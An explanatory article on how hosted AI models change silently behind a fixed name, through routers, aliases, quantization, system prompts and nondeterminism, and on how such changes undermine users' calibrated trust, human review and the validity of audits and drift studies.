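# Trust and Oversight When a Deployed AI Model Changes Without Notice

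## What can change behind a model's name, and who relies on it?

A large language model is a program that generates text in answer to text. Most people who use one don't have their own copy, but send requests over the internet to a provider, the company that runs the model. They specify the model by a name, such as GPT-5.5 Instant or claude-sonnet-4-6. This name gives much less assurance than the version number of an installed program. Version 1.4.2 of a software package stays the same on a customer's machine until somebody replaces it. A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can alter it, or anything around it, without changing the name, price or interface. An alteration is an unannounced change if the people affected get no notice when it takes effect.

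Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, compare this with conventional software security, where an auditor can cite a program's hash, a short string computed from its contents that changes if the contents change. No equivalent links a hosted model's public name to the system that answers a request. They call the missing property referential stability. A name has this property if it keeps referring to the same system for as long as anyone relies on claims about that system.

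### One request, layer by layer

An online shop might use a hosted model to answer its customers, and a customer might type "refund order please". The served system is everything that shapes the reply, and the model itself is only one part of it.

The message first reaches the harness, the software that turns a model into an agent by managing its instructions, memory and tools. An agent is a system that takes actions as well as writing text. The harness combines the customer's message with the shop's refund policy, the earlier conversation and a list of tools, such as one that looks up orders. A shop can write its own harness or rent one, for example through OpenAI's Agents API. An API lets one company's software send requests to another's. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, since 30 October 2026 OpenAI's harness has by default condensed long conversations in the background while the agent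 keeps working, though the model name stayed the same.

A model's name may be an alias or a snapshot. A snapshot is a version, usually with a date in its name, that the provider promises to keep fixed. An alias is a general name that the provider can point at something newer. OpenAI repointed its alias chat-latest on 7 October 2026, after doing the same in May, June and August. The two kinds of name can look alike. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot.

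The provider's router then sends the request to a particular model on a particular server. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in March 2026 the company made the smaller GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying ChatGPT users who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking. The smaller model is not in the menu those users choose from.

The provider may put a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, in front of the customer's words. OpenAI rewrote the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January 2026 to make its default personality more conversational. Filters also screen the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic lists its safety classifiers among the parts that can change under a fixed model name, and a stricter classifier would turn some answers into refusals without any change to the model.

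Reasoning effort is a setting for how much intermediate text a model generates before it answers. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI lowered two of the levels that ChatGPT offers for GPT-5.2 Thinking because users seemed to prefer faster replies. It also accidentally lowered a third level, Extended, and did not restore it until 4 February, so users who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it for more than three weeks.

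The request then reaches the weights, the billions of numbers set during training. These can also change while the model's name stays the same. In January 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o so that its training data ran to June 2024 instead of November 2023, without changing the name.

A provider can also store the same weights with fewer digits, which is called quantization. This saves memory and money but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Several companies may host the same open-weight model (a model whose weights anyone can download), and its performance varies from host to host. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) calls those gaps consistent with differences in quantization, serving software and the templates that format a prompt, but this does not show that quantization caused any particular gap.

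The last layer that can change is the chips and the software that drives them. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for its API customers by reworking this layer, and stated that the weights had not changed. Even with the same weights, such a change can alter the model's answers because it can affect how numbers are rounded.

### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

A model produces text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a raw score *z* for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula known as softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

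$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*T* is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy case that fits the shop. After "refund order please", the model has four candidate tokens, each standing for an action, with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| First action | Chance at temperature 0.5 | Chance at temperature 1 | Chance at temperature 2 |
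|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. At temperature 1, about one in fifty customers who send this exact message will get a denial. Two customers who send it have a 53% chance of getting different first actions, even though nothing in the system has changed between them. In an agent the difference grows, because looking up an order and escalating a case lead to different next steps, and each step affects the one after it.

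The log probability of a token is the logarithm of its probability at temperature 1. In this example it is −0.45 for looking up the order and −3.95 for the denial. Some providers return log probabilities with the answer, which makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose an update raised the chance of a denial from 1.9% to 3%. Someone who saw only the answers would need a great many to notice. The log probability would move from −3.95 to −3.51, which can show up within a few requests. But in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) got log probabilities from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers (an endpoint is one model as one provider serves it). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not provide log probabilities or let customers set the temperature.

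The same request can still get different answers with the temperature set to 0, even though the software then always takes the most probable token. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, 0.1 plus 10²⁰ minus 10²⁰ comes to 0 if the machine does the addition first and 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip groups its additions. Other customers' traffic can therefore slightly change the scores for the shop's request, which can change the token chosen when two are nearly tied.

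Horace He measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025). The prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", sent to one open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that. With routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two versions.

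Like batching, the number and type of chips can change a model's answers, according to the 2025 paper *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The effect is greatest in reasoning models, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the long chain of reasoning that follows.

One odd answer doesn't prove that the model has changed. If the shop's model denies a refund that it granted yesterday, the most likely explanation may well be random sampling. Ten denials in a hundred identical requests, where the shop used to see two, would be stronger evidence of a change.

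### Over time, between users and between requests

Even then, the shop could not conclude that the provider had changed the model since last month, because two people can get different systems under one name on the same day. Drift over time, meaning a measured difference in behaviour under one name, is the obvious interpretation, and the episode with GPT-5.2's reasoning levels was an example.

The same model name can refer to different versions at the same time. A provider may release an update in stages or try two versions on different groups. The version can also depend on the product. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reported that when OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, the newly tuned version went only into the Chat part of ChatGPT, so the name referred to a different version elsewhere. In the same week, users on the free tier were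 moving to a different default model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Geography can matter as well. In October 2025 Anthropic described two types of endpoint for its newer models on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Regional endpoints keep the data within a given area, while global ones route each request to wherever there is capacity.

The system can also differ between requests from the same user. The router that OpenAI launched with GPT-5 examined each query and, as The Decoder described it, sent it either to a fast, cheap model or to a slower one that reasons at more length. A user who asked an easy question and then a hard one could get answers from two models in the same conversation.

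These distinctions affect what a test can detect. Repeating a test every month from one account can reveal drift, but not what a customer in another country gets. A test of simple questions may never reach the model that handles the hard ones.

### How much notice people get

Notice is clearest when users get it at the point of use. Since November 2025, OpenAI's coding tool Codex has offered users a switch to a smaller model when they reach 90% of their usage limit, so those who switch know about the change. A label on each answer can also give notice, if it is accurate. In August 2026, users in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, complained that answers from a smaller model were labeled "5.6 Sol". They inferred this from the quality of the answers, though a reply in the thread promised that a team would look into it.

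More often, the notice is somewhere in a document. OpenAI's release notes record the cut to GPT-5.2's reasoning levels in an entry dated 4 February, which covers events since 10 January. A user who wondered in mid-January why the answers had become thinner could not have learned the reason from that entry. Documentation after the fact helps researchers reconstruct what happened, but it is not much use to somebody deciding whether to trust today's answer.

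In September 2025, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's safety router for ChatGPT was switching single messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a stricter model without notifying the user. Users could find out by asking the chatbot which model was active, but few people ask that unless they already suspect something.

Sometimes there is no notice at all. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. They wrote to four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 are unconfirmed because nobody outside the companies can check them, and the method can't distinguish a new model from a new chip. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, where customers might think they know what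 is running because the weights are published.

### Who relies on the name

The shop and its customer are the system's principals, the people and organisations that it acts for and that should be able to direct or check it. The shop sees much more of the system than the customer does. The customer sees a chat window and may not know that there is a model behind it, let alone which one. A person who uses ChatGPT directly sees a little more, including a menu of models and a page of release notes. The shop sees the name it requested, the settings it sent, the provider's changelog and every reply, and it can keep records and rerun its own tests. It can't see the provider's router, filters or chips.

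Auditors and regulators check models on behalf of people who can't do it themselves. An auditor may get access to a model before its release and test it thoroughly, but afterwards is in much the same position as any customer. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, an outside party can observe only outputs, public documentation and whatever technical data the provider attaches to a reply. The auditor would have to use these to work out whether the system now on sale is the one that passed. A regulator who assesses compliance at one date is even further removed from the served system, and relies on the provider continuing to serve the same thing under that name. Public documents help show what a model was like at release. Anthropic (2026), for instance, publishes summaries of its models' capabilities, safety evaluations and safeguards. Each summary is tied to a model name, so it describes the served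 system only to the extent that the name still refers to the same model.

### Why providers change live systems

Most of the recorded reasons for changing a model are ordinary, and users would welcome many of them. OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant in October 2025 to better recognise people in distress. In March 2026 it reduced how often GPT-5.3 Instant ended replies with teasers like "You'll never believe…". Providers also modify models when somebody finds a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safety training, and delaying those changes could do harm. Being able to change a live system let OpenAI withdraw a version of o4-mini in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, when its automated monitoring picked up a rise in flagged content.

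Providers may also change a model to cut costs or speed up answers, in ways that users may like less. Shorter reasoning, for example, gives faster answers and uses less computing. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that some providers may quietly serve quantized models to save money, or lighter ones when traffic peaks, but they do not document a case. From the outside, it would be hard to tell such a change from an honest attempt to improve the product, since in both cases users see somewhat different answers under the same name.

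Bug fixes can also change a model without changing its name. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed an image-encoding fault that had been degrading their understanding of pictures. OpenAI did announce this fix, and advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations, because any results from those three days no longer described the current models.

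## Why does an unannounced change weaken oversight?

Without OpenAI's notice about the image fault, customers would have kept relying on what they had learned about the models in the first three days. Much of the oversight of AI systems depends on this kind of experience. People can seldom check all of a system's work, so they learn where it tends to fail and look there. An unannounced change can make those habits wrong, even if it improves the system on average.

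### Checking where the errors used to be

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines, describes trust as an attitude that guides how far people rely on a system they can't fully understand. Trust is well calibrated if it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much accept its mistakes, and people who trust it too little do work it could have done for them. Lee and See add that a person should be able to trust one function of a system more than another, and should adjust that trust as the system's abilities change. People with well-calibrated trust therefore rely on a system where it is dependable and check it elsewhere.

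Suppose the online shop's assistant handles 1,000 refund requests a month and gets 100 wrong, all among the 200 orders paid for with gift cards. An employee who has learned this reviews those 200 orders and corrects the mistakes before they reach customers. Then the provider updates the model without notice. The assistant now gets only 60 requests wrong, 10 on gift-card orders and 50 on other orders from abroad. The employee still reviews only gift-card orders, so the other 50 mistakes reach customers, where previously none did, even though the assistant's accuracy has risen from 90% to 94%. The employee's records are also misleading. They show errors among the reviewed orders falling from 100 to 10, so the employee could reasonably decide to review fewer orders.

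### An experiment with updates

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this on people. They hired workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to play a game in which they labeled objects as defective or not. An AI called Marvin recommended a label for each object, and at first it was right 80% of the time. Workers could accept the recommendation or choose "compute", which always gave the right label but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

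At those rates, a worker who always accepted or always computed would earn nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning when Marvin failed. The researchers assigned the true labels at random so that nobody could learn to do the task unaided, but Marvin's mistakes followed a rule, such as failing on every object that was both blue and square.

Each worker labeled 150 objects. Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the rule that determined which objects Marvin mislabeled stayed the same. For another, Marvin made no new mistakes, because it now failed only on a narrower set of objects, such as small blue squares. For a third, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously labeled correctly. Workers did better after an update that introduced no new mistakes. But workers whose Marvin made new mistakes did worse than if they had kept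 the less accurate version, because they had to relearn when to trust it, though their performance later stabilized.

Under these payoffs, a better Marvin could cost a worker money. A worker who knows the original rule accepts 80 recommendations in 100, all of them correct, and earns $3.20. Suppose the updated Marvin makes 15 mistakes in 100, all on objects the worker has learned to accept. Until the worker adjusts, 65 correct recommendations earn $2.60 and 15 wrong ones cost $2.40, so the worker earns only 20 cents.

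The researchers made the penalty harsh to imitate high-stakes work, so the losses would be smaller where mistakes matter less. On the other hand, the workers saw the result of every decision immediately. An employee who approves the wrong refund may not hear about it for weeks and would take longer to relearn. The experiment compared different kinds of update but did not compare a silent update with an announced one.

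### The same score with different errors

A provider that compares only the overall scores of two versions can miss this problem. If two versions each get 90% of cases right and fail on the same cases, a person who checks their output can carry on as before. If they have no errors in common, 10% of all cases go from right to wrong and another 10% go from wrong to right, so one case in five changes while the score stays at 90%. If the two sets of errors were statistically independent, 9% of all cases would go from right to wrong.

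Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, in which *h*₁ is the old version and *h*₂ the new one:

$$C(h_1,h_2)=\frac{\text{number of cases that both versions get right}}{\text{number of cases that the old version gets right}}$$

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. The two 90%-accurate versions with no errors in common would score 80/90, or 0.89.

The researchers also calculated the score for programs that predict whether a convict will reoffend, whether a borrower will default and whether a hospital patient will die. They trained each program on 200 examples and then trained a new version on 5,000. The new versions all performed better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for a program that predicts hospital deaths, whose new version failed on 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. These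 were small, simple programs, and 200 to 5,000 examples is a big jump, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a typical update to a large language model would change. The researchers could raise the scores by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases that the old version got right. Up to a point, this reduced performance only slightly.

Oversight can fail seriously even when the score is high. In the shop, the new version still gets 850 of the old version's 900 correct answers right, a score of 0.94, but all 50 new errors escape review. The important question for the shop is whether the new errors fall where its employee has stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues define compatibility with a single user's habits in these terms, but note that a developer with many users may find it too difficult to track what each has learned to trust.

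### Small changes in an agent

A small loss of reliability at each step can make an agent fail many more of its long tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, every step must succeed, and steps fail independently. At 99% reliability per step, the agent completes 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of its tasks. If an update lowers per-step reliability to 97%, it completes only 54%. If its supervisor inspects a random tenth of the tasks and catches every failure among them, the share of all tasks that fail undetected rises from 16% to 41%.

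| Per 100 tasks | 99% reliability per step | 97% reliability per step |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that succeed | 82 | 54 |
| Tasks that fail | 18 | 46 |
| Failures among the 90 uninspected tasks | 16 | 41 |
| Inspections needed to keep uninspected failures at 16 | 10 | 64 |

A supervisor who knew about the change could inspect more tasks from the start. One who didn't know would have to infer it from only ten inspections. Ten inspections find three failures or fewer about 91% of the time before the update and about 25% of the time after it, so roughly one supervisor in four would see nothing unusual in the first batch. Later batches would probably make the change clear, but another 41 failures get through in each batch of 100 tasks. The example is simplified, and a real agent can sometimes recover from a failed step, which would reduce the damage.

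*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) mathematically models how a population of users comes to rely on AI. In the model, users learn the truth about an AI only when they verify its work, while unverified use gives them a noisier and more optimistic signal. This is an assumption, not an experimental finding, but it fits the supervisor's position, because the 90 uninspected tasks look fine until somebody checks them or complains.

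### Why people are slow to adjust

Research suggests that people's trust in automation lags behind its performance. Lee and See discuss experiments in which people ran simulated industrial plants with the help of automatic controllers. When a controller developed a fault, trust fell gradually, and it recovered slowly after the fault had gone. People also tend to monitor automation less when they trust it highly, so their trust may keep growing even if the automation sometimes fails. In other experiments, people whose only job was to monitor the automation noticed almost all of its failures, while people who also had other tasks noticed fewer. Experienced pilots had the same difficulty.

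People cope better with faults they know about. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and that people still relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. This suggests that notice would help even when a change makes a system worse, because a supervisor who knows about a weakness can work around it.

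Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI to help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right, then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of the trials, their estimate did not change. Biswas and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove people failed to learn, because they may have rounded their answers or left out small changes. One more result also often shouldn't change a well-founded estimate by much. The experiment did not include an update to the AI, so it can't show how long people take to notice one.

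*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarizes research on updates. Zhang and colleagues found that users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. Pareek and colleagues found that simply telling users about an update could help repair their trust after failures. But a notice that doesn't say where the errors now are could restore trust that the new version doesn't deserve.

Experiments therefore support the claims that some updates make a person and an AI perform worse together even though the AI is more accurate, and that people adjust their trust slowly. They do not directly show that people catch fewer errors after a silent change than after an announced one. This is a natural inference, because a person who is told about a change can rerun tests or check more widely straight away, while a person who isn't told has to discover it first. But neither Bansal's game nor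 the older studies of automation involved anyone supervising a language-model agent.

### Update opacity

A supervisor who notices that the answers have changed may still not know why. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gives the example of a doctor who acts on a diagnosis from an AI system. After an update, the system gives a different diagnosis for another patient whose symptoms and medical history are the same in all relevant respects. Hatherley calls this problem update opacity. It occurs when even an expert can't say why, in general, the current version gives a different output from the previous one for the same input.

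The doctor now has to decide which version to believe. The newer version may be better overall and still be wrong about this patient. Hatherley worries that doctors will defer to it anyway, because they are mentally exhausted or assume that the latest version must be the best. Existing tools for explaining a model's output don't solve the problem. Some highlight the parts of a medical image that most influenced a diagnosis, for instance, but they describe only the current version, not how it differs from the last one.

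The doctor in Hatherley's example can at least compare two outputs and ask about the update. Someone who hasn't heard about the change has to rule out chance, and any small differences between the two cases, before they have much reason to suspect an update.

A later paper, *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026), describes the problem as a failure of access to information over time. Sometimes the information doesn't exist in a usable form, because nobody kept adequate logs or records of the old version. Sometimes it exists but people can't get to it, as when a clinician treating an emergency has no time to look through technical documentation. And sometimes people have the information but can't use it. A loan officer would gain nothing from learning that overnight retraining had shifted the weights of a neural network.

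Telling everyone about every change would not help either, because people would miss the important notices among the trivial ones. Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for deciding which changes to disclose.

Hatherley also argues that update opacity could make people slower to relearn when to trust a system. This is plausible, but Bansal and colleagues did not test it. They varied where the new errors fell, not how well the workers understood the reasons for them.

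### What a safety claim refers to

Auditors and researchers rely more on written findings, such as a report that a model refuses dangerous requests, than on habit. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that unannounced changes undermine these findings too, because readers can no longer tell which system a finding is about.

Their formal definition of referential stability involves a name *i*, a context *C* and a resolution *r*, which is whatever leads from the name to a particular configuration of the served system. The context might be a period of time, a country, a group of users or some combination of these. The name is stable over that context if every use of it leads to the same configuration *s*:

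$$r(i;c)=s \quad \text{for every observation } c \text{ in } C$$

A name can refer to the same version for a day but not for a year, or throughout one country but not across two. Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, has several kinds of name that differ in this way. A branch name moves to newer versions by design. A tag is supposed to stay on one version, though someone can move it. A commit hash, like the program hashes that auditors cite, always refers to the same code.

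Suppose an auditor reports that a model won't reveal customers' addresses. The auditor is asserting both that some configuration passed the test and that people who use the model's name will reach that configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim bound if the name is stable over the context in which people will rely on the claim, and unbound if it isn't. An unbound claim may be true of the system the auditor tested, but later users can't tell from the name whether they are using that system. A stable name doesn't make a claim true, since an auditor can be wrong about a system that never changes.

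Ristea and Mavroudis describe three kinds of work that unannounced changes make harder, one of which is replication. Suppose a research group finds that a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and another group later gets 80%. If the model's name always refers to the same version, either the first result was wrong or the groups measured refusals differently. If the version behind the name can change, the model may also have changed between the two tests, and the second group can't go back to the earlier version to find out.

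Unannounced changes also make audits less reliable over time. People expect a certificate to remain valid until the system changes, so they need to know when it does. Otherwise, a regulator has to repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every answer as possibly coming from an uncertified system.

The third problem is that the same model may differ between providers. A company might rely on safety tests of the developer's hosted version of an open-weight model, but rent the model from a cheaper host. That host may have quantized the model, removed some of its safeguards or replaced it with another. The same problem can arise with closed models when a second company sells access to them, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models through Azure.

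This part of the argument is conceptual and doesn't depend on experiments with people. Its main difficulty is deciding how big a change has to be to matter. On a strict reading, even a change of chips would make a model's name unstable. Ristea and Mavroudis say that stability fails when a name leads to "materially different" configurations, and what is material seems to depend on the claim being made about the model. A finding about refusals would probably still hold after a change of chips, but a finding about the exact wording of answers might not. They also found that OpenAI's backend identifiers varied even under dated snapshots, which is evidence that configurations changed but not necessarily that behaviour did. An auditor can renew a claim by repeating the test, but the new result can be relied on only until the next change.

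### Do only the results matter?

Many users might reply that they want good answers and don't care which version produces them. Philosophers who defend a related view, computational reliabilism, argue that a person is justified in accepting a system's output if the system is demonstrably reliable. If a silent update makes the system more reliable, it is hard to see what users have lost.

This is a good reply where nobody checks the system's work. If the shop had no reviewer, the update would have cut the mistakes that reached customers from 100 to 60. It is also a good reply when an update introduces no new errors, as Bansal's experiment showed. Stopping updates would not help, because a model can get worse as the world around it changes. Hatherley mentions a hospital whose neighbourhood gentrifies, so that its patients no longer resemble those in the model's training data.

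But where people do check, the relevant measure is how well the person and the system perform together. In Bansal's experiment, that could fall while the system's accuracy rose. Average accuracy also doesn't show which people the errors affect. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital and has learned to trust it for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes mistakes about the elderly. If a fifth of the patients are elderly and all the remaining errors concern them, the system is wrong about one elderly patient in ten.

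Computational reliabilism also requires someone to demonstrate the model's reliability, and each demonstration applies to a particular version. After a silent update, the provider may have new test results, while the shop has only its experience with the old version. The new version may well serve the shop better, but the shop doesn't have any evidence of that yet.

Hatherley considers another objection, that human experts also change their minds, often without telling their colleagues. One answer is that a colleague can explain why their advice has changed. A language model will also produce an explanation if asked, but it can't rerun the earlier version to check, so the explanation may be only a guess. Hatherley's point about scale is more convincing. If one doctor picks up a bad habit, colleagues who still work in the old way may catch the mistakes, but an update to a shared system can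 change the advice on the same day in every hospital that uses it.

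## What have studies found when they tested the same model again later?

If an update changes the advice in every hospital on the same day, asking the same questions before and after it should reveal the change. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known test of this kind. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that then powered ChatGPT. Many users had complained that the models were changing, and Zou told VentureBeat that the researchers wanted to check this more systematically. They had some reason to expect changes, because their 2022 study of simpler commercial machine-learning services had found significant shifts in about a third of cases.

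### GPT-4 in March and June

The researchers sent each version the same prompts through OpenAI's API and set the temperature to 0.1 to limit randomness. They used eight tasks, with different measures of success. For sensitive questions and an opinion survey, they counted how often the model answered instead of declining. For programming problems, they sent the output unaltered to LeetCode, a website that runs and tests code. They also recorded how long the answers were and how often the two versions gave different final answers to the same question. These were the results for GPT-4:

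| Task | Measure | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers in a range | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Answered | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Easy programming problems | Ran and passed the tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | Exactly right | 1.2% | 37.8% |
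| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Visual puzzles | Exactly right | about 25% | 27.4% |

(A happy number eventually becomes 1 if you keep replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, which gives 1 + 0 = 1.) GPT-3.5 often moved in the opposite direction. Its accuracy on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, while its score on the Wikipedia questions fell by almost 9 points.

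Some of the biggest changes were in the format of the answers. In June, GPT-4 put quotation marks around its code, which help a web page display the code but stop it from running. Once the researchers removed this extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version 52%. The June version was therefore better at programming, even though its score with the extra text was four fifths lower than the March version's.

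In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets. It followed this instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version used the brackets but capitalized the first letter of the answer. A person would hardly notice, but a program that looked for "[yes]" would have missed nearly every answer. On the Wikipedia questions, the formatting problem occurred in March instead. GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer but didn't give it in the format that the surrounding software expected, so the software returned an error.

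A model isn't supposed to answer the sensitive questions directly, so the drop from 21% to 5% was probably an improvement in safety. With a popular jailbreak, the share of these questions that GPT-4 answered also fell, from 78% to 31%. But its refusals became less informative. In March a refusal might include a paragraph of reasons, while in June it tended to be just an apology.

### Why the prime-number result changed

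The original draft of the paper reported a much larger fall in accuracy on prime numbers, from 97.6% to 2.4%. Journalists wrote headlines asking whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. But the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in that test were prime, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering yes.

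On the same test with 500 composite numbers (numbers that aren't prime), the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. The researchers concluded that both versions were mostly guessing. Even when the March version listed the possible divisors step by step, it usually didn't carry out the divisions.

For the revised paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to their test of 500 primes. The June version got 12 of the primes right (2.4%) and 499 of the composites, for an overall score of 51.1%. A program that always answered "composite" would score 50%. The June version's score therefore rose from 2.4% to 51.1% because the test had changed, while its behaviour was the same.

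If the March version still got 488 of the primes right, it must have got 352 of the composites right to reach 84%. This seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that it called nearly everything prime. The difference may come from the choice of numbers, because Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, many of which are even or end in 5. The March version could probably recognize those easy cases but not the hard ones.

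Yes/no questions are especially prone to this problem, and newer models have it too. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put moral dilemmas to ten recent models in 1.35 million trials. In every configuration, the answers depended partly on features such as the order of the options or the words "yes" and "no". If an update makes a model more inclined to answer no, its lower score on a test where the right answer is always yes will look like a loss of ability.

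### Behaviour and capability

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished between a model's capabilities and its behaviour. A model gets most of its capabilities from an expensive first stage of training, which companies don't repeat for an existing model. Cheaper fine-tuning then changes how the model responds to particular prompts. They argued that the study showed a change in behaviour but no loss of capability. The programming results support this argument, since the June version could write better code than its score suggested.

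Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that this distinction matters less to people who rely on a model. A company whose prompt stops working has a problem even if another prompt might still get the right answer. In the prime number test, for instance, both versions received an instruction to think step by step. The March version did so and wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version usually answered in one word. The instruction raised accuracy by 24 percentage points in March and by almost nothing in June.

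The study compared two versions that OpenAI had labeled with their dates and that developers could choose between, so it didn't catch a silent change. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI employee Logan Kilpatrick had also said that models in the API don't change without notice to users. The results indicate how much behaviour could change for a customer whose alias moved from one version to the other, but not how often providers change models secretly.

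The evidence that behaviour changed still holds up. On the opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. When the researchers asked the same version twice, only 2.8% changed in March and 7.0% in June, so chance can't explain most of the difference. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so between 4.2% and 8.2% of all its answers must have gone from right to wrong. Someone who had learned where the March version made mistakes would still have had to find these new ones.

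These changes are not necessarily typical. Chen and colleagues chose simple tasks to show that large changes can happen, and they mention another project, ChatLog, in which most changes on common benchmarks were below 5%. Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general. The widely copied claim that 91% of models drift within 90 days has no traceable study behind it.

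### Later tests of chat apps

Ordinary users of a chat app can't choose a dated snapshot, so tests of the apps come closest to their experience. In *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, Ozturk, Ergul and colleagues (2025) put 102 questions about bowel disease to ChatGPT-4 in 2024, each in a new chat, and repeated them after 15 and 180 days. It answered 46 of the 51 multiple-choice questions correctly at first, then 47, then 43. On the 51 true/false questions, it got 47 right, then 47, then 50.

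These results could easily be due to chance. Between days 15 and 180, seven multiple-choice answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. The researchers also asked each question only once per occasion, so they couldn't measure how much the answers varied on a single day.

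*Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* (Aydogan, Köksal and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 X-rays of bones in December 2025 and again a month later, using the same prompt. No model's accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount, but individual readings did change. ChatGPT went from right to wrong on eight images and from wrong to right on four. The paper also reports that ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 5.2 points, but a net loss of four images out of 300 is only 1.3 points, so the exact figures are unreliable.

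Over a shorter period, *AI in respiratory care* reported no significant change in any of six models that answered the same questions on seven days. ChatGPT-5 correctly answered between 54 and 58 of 60 yes/no questions each day. With so few questions, a small change would have been hard to distinguish from this normal variation.

### Tests through the API

Researchers can run far more questions through an API, and many use an alias to follow the current version. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through the same alias twice, two months apart. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), they found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. This is more worrying than a change of a few points on an exam, but testing on only two dates can't show when the behaviour changed or whether it changed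 more than once.

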